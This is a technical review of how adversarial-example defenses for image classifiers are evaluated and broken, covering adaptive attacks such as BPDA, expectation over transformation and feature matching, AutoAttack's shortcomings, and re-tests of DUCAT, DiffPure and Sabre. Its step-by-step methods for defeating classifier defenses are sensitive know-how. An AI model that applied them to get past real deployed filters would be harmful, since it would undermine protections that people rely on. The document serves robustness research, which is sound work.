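An attack on a defense that filters images before classifying them should treat the filter and classifier as a single function. One such defense uses a sparse Fourier transform. Its inventors computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and showed that the filter repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran an existing attack on the filter and classifier together, and fooled the defense by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool a model without the defense.

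However, the loss need not include every quantity the defense computes. One generative classifier combines three networks, four scoring terms and a detector, but only one of the terms varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy below 5%.

The loss should also match how the defense makes its decision. Pang and colleagues' 2020 defense, against which APGD-CE failed badly, assigns an image to the class whose centre is nearest in an internal feature space. Tramèr and colleagues minimized the distance to each wrong centre in turn, which reduced the defense's accuracy to below 0.5%.

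Sometimes the original loss is fine and the attack just stops too early. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree on the wrong classes. Its inventors ran PGD for 10 steps and reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. This is how the figure fell as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
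| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It can therefore succeed where PGD, which starts near the original, gets stuck.

A weak attack also causes problems when defenders use it for adversarial training, because the model learns to resist only that attack. Several defenses in the study, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than the same kind of network trained adversarially without the defense.

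### Steps without a usable gradient

To compute a gradient, software runs the image forward through the model to get the loss. It then works backward through the model's stages, multiplying by the derivative of each. If any stage has a derivative of zero, the gradient is zero for every stage before it.

Suppose a filter rounds every value in the image to the nearest multiple of 10. Small changes to the input usually leave the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases:

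1. Find a smooth function that roughly matches the problematic stage. For a filter that changes the image only slightly, the identity function will often do.
2. Run the image forward through the real defense, including the real filter.
3. On the way back, use the derivative of the smooth function for that stage.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the resulting gradient, and repeat.

If g is the filter, f is the classifier's loss and the substitute is the identity, this amounts to

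∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For example, the filter rounds a value of 124 to 120 before it reaches the classifier. If the classifier's gradient at 120 points upward, a step of size 2 moves the original value to 126, which the filter rounds to 130. The attacker could not have found this jump from the true gradient.

These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The real filter has to stay in the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that replacing it in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker or useless.

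PixelDefend is a purification defense, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 and thought it impractical to compute gradients through the cleaning process. BPDA avoided that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. Another defense, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The identity function doesn't suit this encoding, so the team replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. On a network without adversarial training, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the inventors' own attack.

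BPDA works only if a smooth function approximates the stage it replaces reasonably well. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on arbitrary functions. The original evaluation of the two-check detector had used it that way on two of its four loss terms.

### Random defenses

An attacker who computes the gradient of a random model from a single draw may find an image that fails on the next one. Expectation over transformation (EoT), the averaging that AutoAttack also applies to such models, uses many draws r₁, …, rₙ for each step:

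∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

One defense published at ICLR 2018 randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph. Its inventors tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and said a broader attack was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EoT) to sample new patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model in ten out of ten trials.

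When a defense is random, the attack has to average over that randomness while it searches for an adversarial example. Mixup Inference blends the input with random images and averages the model's outputs. Its inventors ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished adversarial examples, which left the model with about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending and averaging in every gradient computation, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defense.

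Attacking some defenses requires both BPDA and averaging over randomness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and the reconstruction has no usable gradient. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, and also averaging over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%. For the adversarially trained version, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, while the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 40%.

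### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) masks gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2020) replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values in a layer to zero, with one that keeps only the k largest values:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise

With k = 2, a layer with the values (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the third value to 0.51, the output becomes (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). Before the change, the gradient through the third value was zero because the layer had set that value to zero. Over many layers, such jumps break the loss surface into small pieces. The gradient gives the slope of the current piece but not the drop or rise at its edge.

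Tramèr and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks that kept a tenth of the values in each layer. The claimed robust accuracy at 8/255 was 13.1% without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. The defense's inventors had used gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without a clear trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss around natural images, they saw the plateaus.

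They concluded that the attack needed the average slope over a region much wider than a plateau. Their text describes estimating it from finite differences, which require only the model's outputs:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the budget itself.
2. Compute the loss at x + δ and at x − δ.
3. Multiply δ by the difference between the two losses. If the loss is higher at x + δ, this points towards δ, and otherwise away from it.
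4. Average over 20,000 random perturbations and take a step in the resulting direction.

After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (The formula printed in the paper averages gradients at the perturbed points instead. That would ignore the jumps between plateaus, so finite differences are the likelier reading.)

Croce and Hein tested k-WTA with AutoAttack on a different network, a DenseNet-121, at 0.031:

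| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.28% |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% |
| Published robust accuracy | 52.4% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.50% |

A reader might take 18.50% for modest robustness. The networks differ, so the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% doesn't cleanly measure what tailoring gained. The tailored attack also used far more computation, with about two million perturbations per image (20,000 in each of 100 steps) against 5,000 queries for Square Attack. The longer run of Square Attack reached 8.0%, which suggests that computation explains part of the gap.

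### A detector of adversarial examples

A detector gives the attacker two tasks, to change the predicted class and to avoid rejection. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) proposes a detector that adds random noise to the image and watches the logits. For the predicted class y and any other class i, it computes

D = E[zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

The first term is the average lead of class i over class y under noise, and the second is the lead of y over i without noise. The detector rejects the image if D exceeds a threshold for any class i.

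Suppose the detector rejects an image when D exceeds 2. On a natural image, y leads class i by 5 without noise and by 4.5 with it, so D = −4.5 + 5 = 0.5, and the detector accepts the image. PGD makes the model extremely confident in y. If y leads by 30 without noise and by 12 with it, D = −12 + 30 = 18, and the detector rejects the image. An attack that looks for the smallest change ends just across the decision boundary, where y might lead by only 0.1. Noise easily moves such an image back across the boundary, so class i might lead by 3 on average. Then D = 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, and the detector rejects this image too.

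Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with EoT, which makes the adversarial example stable under noise. That lowers the first term, but PGD still makes the second too high. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they needed an adversarial example with both the stability and the confidence of a natural image.

They used feature matching, a technique that Sabour and colleagues had published in 2016. The attacker picks a natural image x* from another class and changes x, within the budget, until the model represents both images in nearly the same way:

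minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

Here the attack matches the logits, but it can match an inner layer instead. If the match is close, anything the detector computes from those values will also look natural. Against the generative classifier for CIFAR-10, matching an inner layer fooled both the classifier and its detector every time.

*The Odds are Odd* claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. Logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A stronger setting with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because it needs looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many natural images. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EoT to the matching loss, so that the logits also matched under noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%. *The Odds are Odd* had also used EoT, but with the wrong loss.

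The result holds when the detector is paired with an ordinary classifier. Matching the logits of another class is much harder on an adversarially trained network, and Tramèr and colleagues left the combination of such a network with the detector as an open problem.

### Would AutoAttack have been enough?

AutoAttack appeared the same year, and two of the three reviewers whose comments NeurIPS published asked what it meant for this work. One asked whether the recurring failures could be turned into a few automated strategies. The other noted that PGD with better settings had broken many of the defenses, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a careful tailored attack.

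In their reply, also published by NeurIPS, Tramèr and colleagues named four defenses on which the suite was weaker but gave a figure only for k-WTA. They said it was unclear how to apply AutoAttack to five detectors, and that AutoAttack could not directly handle a speech recognizer or a threat model that limits the number of changed pixels. The table combines their results with those of Croce and Hein. Percentages are accuracies unless noted, and an arrow points from the original or reproduced result to the result of the tailored attack.

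| Defense | Tailored attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% → 0.16% | 18.50%, on another network |
| ME-Net | 35% → 15% | 18.2% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% → 32% | 26.3% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% → 37% and 30% → 11% | Weaker, no figure given |
| Generative classifier | Always succeeds on CIFAR-10 | Weaker, no figure given |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | Under 0.5% | 0.00% |
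| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% → 0%, budget 0.01 | 0.00%, budget 0.02 |
| The Odds are Odd | Detection 71.4% → 0% | Unclear how to apply |
| Two-check detector | 0%, with 0% detection | Unclear how to apply |
| Temporal Dependency (speech) | Always succeeds, with slightly more distortion than on an undefended model | Not directly applicable |
| Sparse Fourier transform | As easy to fool as an undefended model | Not directly applicable |
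| Error-correcting codes | 57% → under 5% | None reported |
| EMPIR | 1.5% | None reported |
| Mixup Inference | 57% → 43.9% | None reported |

AutoAttack did as well as the tailored attack on two of the thirteen defenses. The reply also lists ME-Net among the defenses on which AutoAttack did worse, but this is true only of the version without adversarial training. On the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to almost six points below the tailored attack's result. The three-point difference on the other version is weak evidence, because Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images and the two teams may not have tested identical networks.

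The stronger argument for tailoring comes from the defenses that the suite can't test in their complete form. AutoAttack's losses measure whether a classifier is wrong, and none of them includes a detector's decision. (The two defenses with no figure also have a detection step, so the comparison presumably covered only their classifiers.)

Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out that most of the defenses in Croce and Hein's evaluation used adversarial training. This changes the network's weights but not the way it processes an image, so testing such a defense usually requires no special attack. Tramèr and colleagues had left these defenses out of their own study, so AutoAttack's good record and its poor results on their thirteen defenses come from different kinds of defense.

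The paper concludes much more broadly that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In support, Tramèr and colleagues offer what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem, that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. The reply gives a recipe for defeating AutoAttack, which starts with a model on which FAB and Square Attack fail and adds a layer that rounds values to defeat PGD. Every component of AutoAttack then fails, although an attacker who knows about the layer can easily get around it. The recipe is even easier than they suggest, because FAB also relies on gradients, so the rounding would stop it.

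This argument applies to any attack fixed before the defense exists. It doesn't rule out a program that inspects the defense first and then chooses a loss and an algorithm, which later researchers tried to build. The thirteen cases don't test that possibility either, since the only automated tool in the comparison was a fixed suite. The evidence from 2020 does support the reply's narrower claim that "static automated attack strategies are not sufficient".

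The case studies suggest that some of the work could be automated. Most of the drop in Ensemble Diversity's accuracy under attack came from more steps, larger steps and repeated runs, all of which a program can try. The attack on *The Odds are Odd* came from discovering that its detector rejects both unusually confident and unusually fragile predictions, and that kind of discovery would be much harder to automate.

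## Why a fixed suite misses some defenses

In a 2020 thought experiment, Tramèr and colleagues described how to defeat AutoAttack. Several real defenses published since then have scored well under the suite but lost much of that accuracy under a later attack.

If a suite misses a defense's weakness because its attacks optimize the wrong objective, more computation doesn't help, and someone has to change the objective. Better settings may be enough when the objective is right but the gradients are poor.

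### An extra class that absorbs the attack

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an altered image the same label as the original. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, consider this requirement too strict. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four adversarial training methods and found that the methods mostly failed on the same images. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples always succeeded.

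The defense DUCAT gives the network a second, "dummy" output for every class, which makes twenty outputs on CIFAR-10. During training, the target for an unaltered cat image is mostly "cat" and partly "dummy cat", while the target for an adversarially altered cat image is mostly "dummy cat" and partly "cat". At run time, the defense picks the highest of the twenty outputs and, if it is a dummy class, replaces it with the original class. An altered cat image classified as "dummy cat" is therefore still labeled "cat".

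Increasing robustness usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but DUCAT seemed to improve both. When added to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, trace the second gain to a mismatch between the suite's goal and the defense's decision rule. Let K be the number of classes, z_y the logit of the correct class and z_{y+K} the logit of its dummy. An attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds if

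z_y − max { z_i : i ≠ y } < 0

An attack on the dummy-class defense succeeds only if some output outside the pair beats both members of it:

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max { z_i : i ≠ y and i ≠ y+K } < 0

Suppose an attack on a cat produces the logits 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog", with everything else lower. The first expression is 2 − 5 = −3, so AutoAttack registers a success. The second is 5 − 3 = 2, and the defense still outputs "cat". An attack that only tries to lower "cat" relative to the other outputs will often produce this result, because the training has made "dummy cat" the easiest class to reach.

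This explains an overestimate only if the search and the final count followed different rules. If AutoAttack had also done the counting, every image in a dummy class would have counted against the defense, and the figure would have been too low. Presumably AutoAttack accepted "dummy cat" as a successful attack on a cat image, and the testers then scored that label as correct. AutoAttack stops working on an image after the first success, so it would have stopped at "dummy cat" without looking for "dog".

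Yu and colleagues' attack, DAWA, raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its dummy:

L = α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y+K)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

The weight shifts towards whichever member of the pair has the higher logit. In the example, with c = 1, α is about 0.05, so 95% of the weight falls on "dummy cat". DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, which prevents the same rounding problem that the DLR loss avoids. The basic version takes 100 steps, while a stronger version takes 1,000 and also targets the wrong classes one at a time.

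The next table compares the same training methods with and without dummy classes, at a budget of 8/255. MART and Cons-AT are two other forms of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues reported the first two columns of results, and the last column comes from the stronger version of Yu and colleagues' attack.

| Dataset and training | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, DAWA |
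|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the one without them. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the networks in the first column were tested only with AutoAttack, but that suite has generally been reliable on ordinary adversarial training. DUCAT seems to have traded robustness for accuracy on unaltered images.

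On the PGD-trained network, DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps, so a lack of computation does not explain AutoAttack's weaker result. Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the first condition with the sign reversed, was less effective than ordinary PGD, leaving accuracy at 73.03% compared with 62.71%. This is expected if the loss directly rewards raising the dummy output.

The exact figures are a little uncertain. A chart in Yu and colleagues' paper gives, without explanation, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the stronger DAWA for what appears to be the same defense. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so the chart may show a single network. Either way, the drop is about 30 percentage points.

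### Would merging the outputs have repaired the suite?

A tester could give AutoAttack a model with K outputs instead of 2K by merging each pair:

m_j = max(z_j, z_{j+K})

The class with the highest merged score is always the defense's final answer. The second condition then becomes

m_y − max { m_i : i ≠ y } < 0

which is the ordinary success condition for a K-class model. AutoAttack would search and count by the right rule without any change to its algorithms or settings, and the wrapper would take only a few lines of code.

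Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the merged output is insufficient because the loss isn't designed to keep an attack from getting stuck in a dummy class. That applies to the raw outputs, but after merging, the dummy is no longer a separate class. They don't report running AutoAttack on merged outputs, so their results don't show how well it would have done.

Their own loss suggests that it would have done well. Suppose the tester merges each pair by adding its two probabilities and uses ordinary cross-entropy, −log(p_y + p_{y+K}). The gradient with respect to z_y is

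p_y − p_y / (p_y + p_{y+K})

The fraction equals α when c = 1, and the same calculation for z_{y+K} gives 1 − α. So DAWA's gradient is the cross-entropy gradient on the merged model, except for the logit rescaling and the choice of c. On the PGD-trained network, the best c was about 2.

Adding the probabilities probably works better than taking the maximum. The maximum passes a gradient only to the larger of the two, which corresponds to a very large c, a setting that Yu and colleagues found weaker. But the sum and the maximum can give different top classes, so the tester should still check each finished image against the defense's own decision rule.

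DAWA therefore shows that AutoAttack, as the testers applied it, greatly overstated the robustness of these networks, but not that the suite's algorithms are too weak. The fix still takes some tailoring, because a tester has to learn how the defense reaches its answer to know that the outputs need merging.

Wang and colleagues present the mapping as an additional obstacle because it happens at run time, outside the network's computation. That may hinder an attacker who has only the network, but a white-box attacker knows the mapping and can add it back to the computation. AutoAttack did expose an earlier version of their idea, which assigned all unaltered images to the original classes and all altered ones to the dummy classes. That version did very well against the 10-step PGD attack used in its training but failed against AutoAttack.

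### Diffusion purification

With purification defenses, AutoAttack has the right goal but struggles to reach it. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, cleans each image with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. The defense works in three stages:

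1. Add random noise ε to the image x, which gives x(t\*) = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t\* increases.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from t\* to remove the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of unaltered and adversarial images closer together. More noise therefore hides more of the attacker's changes, but it also destroys more of the picture. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, they chose t\* = 0.1, on a scale where t = 1 is pure noise.

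The defense is hard to attack through its gradients because each image passes through the diffusion network many times, and storing the resulting thousands of layers for the backward pass takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. They combined it with AutoAttack and averaged gradients over 20 random draws (EoT). Measured robust accuracy was 70.64%, more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra data.

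In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) questioned gradients computed with the adjoint method, which is exact in theory but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a "surrogate process" that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, making it short enough to differentiate directly. They then tested the finished images on the full defense.

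Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, kept the full process but divided it into segments. Their method stores only the intermediate images, then rebuilds and differentiates one segment at a time, so the memory needed hardly grows with the number of steps. They also added a second loss that rewards differences between the noisy images on the way in and the corresponding images on the way out:

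L = L_cls + λ · E_t [ w(t) · distance(x_t, x′_t) ]

L_cls is an ordinary classification loss, x_t is the image at time t while the defense is adding noise, and x′_t is the image at time t while the defense is removing it. The second term depends on intermediate steps, so computing its gradient doesn't require backpropagating through the whole computation.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, varied the number of random draws. The table lists the main measurements of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

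| Measured by | Attack | Gradient and settings | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EoT | Approximate gradient | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint, 20 draws | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EoT | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EoT | Surrogate, 200 steps, 20 draws | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Square Attack | None | 82.81% |
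| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | Segment by segment, extra loss | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | 20 steps, 1 draw | 69.04% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD with EoT | 20 steps, 10 draws | 55.96% |

The fall in robust accuracy depends on both the gradient and the choice of attack. With adjoint gradients, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than PGD, leaving accuracy at 70.64% compared with 74.38%. Switching to surrogate gradients lowered accuracy by only seven points under AutoAttack but by more than 27 under PGD.

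Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomized defenses. One possible reason is that APGD, one of its attacks, keeps returning to the best point it has found. If the loss changes with each random draw, that point may only have looked best by luck. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image after one success, which may be luck too. Kang and colleagues kept attacking images that the model had already misclassified, because one wrong answer from a randomized model doesn't mean it will usually be wrong.

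Square Attack, the component meant to detect masked gradients, was the least effective, reducing accuracy only from 89.02% to 82.81%. Noise in the scores probably obscures which changes help the attack. Including a gradient-free attack therefore does little to prevent a suite from overestimating the robustness of a randomized defense.

### How far the DiffPure figures can be compared

Nie et al. and Lee and Kim each tested a random sample of 512 images on the same type of classifier, a WideResNet-28-10. Their results with BPDA were 81.40% and 81.45%, so differences in the model are unlikely to explain the later fall. With 512 images, the sampling error is about two points.

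Kang and colleagues used the same type of classifier, but every robust accuracy they report for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128. This suggests a sample of only 128 images, with a sampling error of more than four points. The close match between 46.84% and 46.88% is therefore partly a coincidence. Liu and colleagues' 55.96% is higher because their attack was weaker, with a tenth of the steps and half the draws of Lee and Kim's.

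The agreement between the two lowest figures doesn't mean that they are close to the true value, because both are upper bounds and both attacks follow gradients through a random process. Still, a new objective probably wasn't needed to bring DiffPure's robust accuracy below 50%, since Lee and Kim did so with PGD. Kang and colleagues changed the gradients and the loss at the same time, so their comparison with the original attack can't show how much the extra loss contributed.

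The extra work may have mattered more on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 at 4/255, robust accuracy was 40.93% in the original AutoAttack evaluation, 38.71% under Lee and Kim's PGD, which used only 20 steps, and 28.13% under DiffAttack.

These figures also depend on how the tester counts success against a randomized model. Suppose the defense misclassifies an altered image in 30% of its random draws. A tester who checks the image once will count it as robust 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.7⁵). The threat model must specify whether the attacker gets one attempt or several, because laboratories that assume different numbers of attempts will report different robust accuracies for the same images.

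### Where the remaining robustness comes from

Liu and colleagues asked whether diffusion models remove adversarial changes or just make the best direction of attack hard to find. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defense would use on each image, so the attacker could compute the gradient of the same calculation that would produce the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested two variants of the defense. The first draws random numbers both when adding noise and when removing it. It kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the numbers used to add noise, but lost most of that robustness when the attacker knew both sets. The second variant draws random numbers only when adding noise, and knowing them was enough to defeat it. The researchers conclude that the defense relies mainly on randomness and may be weak at removing adversarial changes.

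This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box one, who knows the design but not the fresh random numbers. The experiment therefore explains the defense's robustness but doesn't refute it, unless an attacker can predict the random number generator. Nie and colleagues had already found evidence that the robustness depends on randomness. When they replaced the random removal of noise with a deterministic version, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

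Purification can even harm a classifier that is already robust. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than separately. Lee and Kim repeated the test with their stronger attack and found that moderate purification lowered an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Accuracy fell to 52.97% when the defense added more noise.

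Lee and Kim also proposed a purification defense that adds little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. It scored 70.47% under AutoAttack and 55.82% under their PGD attack, so accuracy was again higher under the suite than under the better attack. Even the higher of the two PGD results for purification is below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained network of the same type.

### Other defenses that compute at test time

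DiffPure is one of many adaptive test-time defenses, which do extra computation on each new image to change the image or adjust the model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None improved significantly on the fixed classifier it was meant to protect, some weakened it, and all made classification slower.

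A test-time defense thus needs two measurements, one with the extra computation and one without it. Lee and Kim provide both for SODEF, which adds a block designed to pull altered inputs back to a stable, correctly classified point. These are the results of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model and gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier without SODEF | 53.69% |
| With SODEF, adjoint gradient | 57.76% |
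| With SODEF, direct gradient | 49.28% |

SODEF appears to add four points of robustness when the attack suite uses the adjoint gradient, but it lowers robustness by more than four points when the same suite uses the direct gradient. Better configuration would therefore have caught this failure.

Lee and Kim also re-tested three defenses that researchers had evaluated with BPDA's approximate gradients. ADP and GDMP clean the image with generative models, and DISCO predicts the unaltered colour of each pixel.

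| Defense | BPDA | Gradient through the defense |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA was thus a poor choice for these defenses, probably because the identity function only roughly approximates many rounds of purification. For ADP, AutoAttack with better gradients reached 59.53%, which was better than BPDA but 26 points behind PGD with averaging.

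A weak attack can also lead designers to make a defense worse. GDMP steers the cleaned image to stay similar to the input, and Lee and Kim compared three versions of this guidance:

| Guidance | Unaltered images | BPDA | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel differences (MSE) | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

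Judged by BPDA, guidance raises accuracy on unaltered images at almost no cost, and a designer would choose the third version. The stronger attack shows that guidance preserves the attacker's changes along with the picture. The version that looks best by the first two columns has almost no robustness left.

### Defenses with many parts

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) feeds a classifier noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers. Attacks on the model produced changes to the image that people could recognize as features of the target class. This evidence was persuasive because it suggested that the model relied on the same features as people do.

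Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that both its randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard tailored techniques reduced its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to at most 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to at most 14% on CIFAR-100.

The attack used known techniques, so this failure resembles DiffPure's more than DUCAT's. A suite that used suitable averaging and handled the combined predictions better might have exposed most of the weakness. But someone first had to work out which parts of the defense were interfering with the gradients, which is harder when a defense has many parts.

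### Errors in code

Some defenses appear robust because of a mistake in the code that evaluates them. Sabre, a defense accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, is one example. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024), Nicholas Carlini re-tested Sabre, found clear signs of masked gradients in its published results, and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

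Sabre's designers responded by modifying the defense and adding a component their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in the new version, and changing one more line of code brought its robust accuracy below the baseline's. The designers then changed the defense again, and he reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by disabling one line of code during the attack.

No new objective was necessary, but a better suite wouldn't have helped much either, because the fault affects any gradient attack that runs through the faulty line of code. The error-correcting defense that Tramèr and colleagues broke had a similar problem. In both cases, the way to find the cause was to read the source code.

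Tailored attacks are new code, usually less thoroughly tested than a public suite. If a bug makes an attack too weak, its result is still a valid but loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The more serious errors make an attack look stronger than it is. An attack may exceed the perturbation budget, for instance by skipping the projection after its last step or by applying the budget to rescaled pixel values. It may also count an image as misclassified when the full defense would have classified it correctly. Its result is then not a valid upper bound, and it can make a sound defense look broken.

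An invalid attack, unlike a weak one, is easy to detect if the attackers save their images. Someone else can measure the largest change to each image, confirm that every pixel value is legal, and run the complete defense on the saved files. If the defense is randomized, they should use new random draws, because the attackers may have kept only the draws that succeeded.

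## Signs that a suite's result cannot be trusted

A tester who has only a suite's result for a new defense can still check for signs that the attacks malfunctioned. The checks below require no new attack, but each can miss a bad evaluation, and some have wrongly flagged good ones.

### Defenses that RobustBench turns away

RobustBench keeps AutoAttack's figures dependable partly by refusing the kinds of defense on which the suite tends to fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, set out three restrictions in 2021:

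| A model must | Reason |
|---|---|
| Have gradients that are generally not zero | Gradient attacks get no direction, gradient-free attacks are weaker, and BPDA is hard to standardize |
| Give the same answer every time | Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, averaging may not be enough, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition |
| Run no optimization loop when it classifies an image | Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually need hand-made losses |

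These rules exclude filters that round pixel values, diffusion purification such as DiffPure, and many test-time defenses. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this may bias the ranking and promise to lift a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes.

The ranking has probably excluded few good defenses so far. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied only on zero gradients, and the nine test-time defenses that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined brought no significant gain. Under better attacks, DiffPure proved less robust than ordinary adversarial training. But a robust randomized defense would never appear in the ranking, so the ranking can't show whether it has excluded one. The ban on randomness also covers methods that use random noise to certify robustness, not only to obstruct attackers.

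People who run a ranking can refuse a model, but testers who have to evaluate whatever a supplier delivers usually can't, so they need another way to tell whether the suite has worked.

### A warning flag and a second column

k-Winners-Take-All satisfies all three restrictions, and AutoAttack still overstated its robustness. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which brought the suite's figure to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

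AutoAttack warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images out of 10,000) beyond the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench marks entries that trigger this warning as potentially unreliable, and in 2021 k-Winners-Take-All was the only entry marked. AutoAttack also warns users whose models break the three restrictions.

By this rule, the sparse network that Melis and colleagues tested would easily trigger the warning, since Square Attack added 11 points there, but their WideResNet would not. The certified digit classifier from 2020 would almost certainly trigger it too, because Square Attack beat the best gradient-based attack by 0.9 points. However, the classifier's certificate shows that AutoAttack's final figure was at most 0.64 points too high. The warning is evidence that the gradients are unreliable, but the suite's figure may still be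 close to correct.

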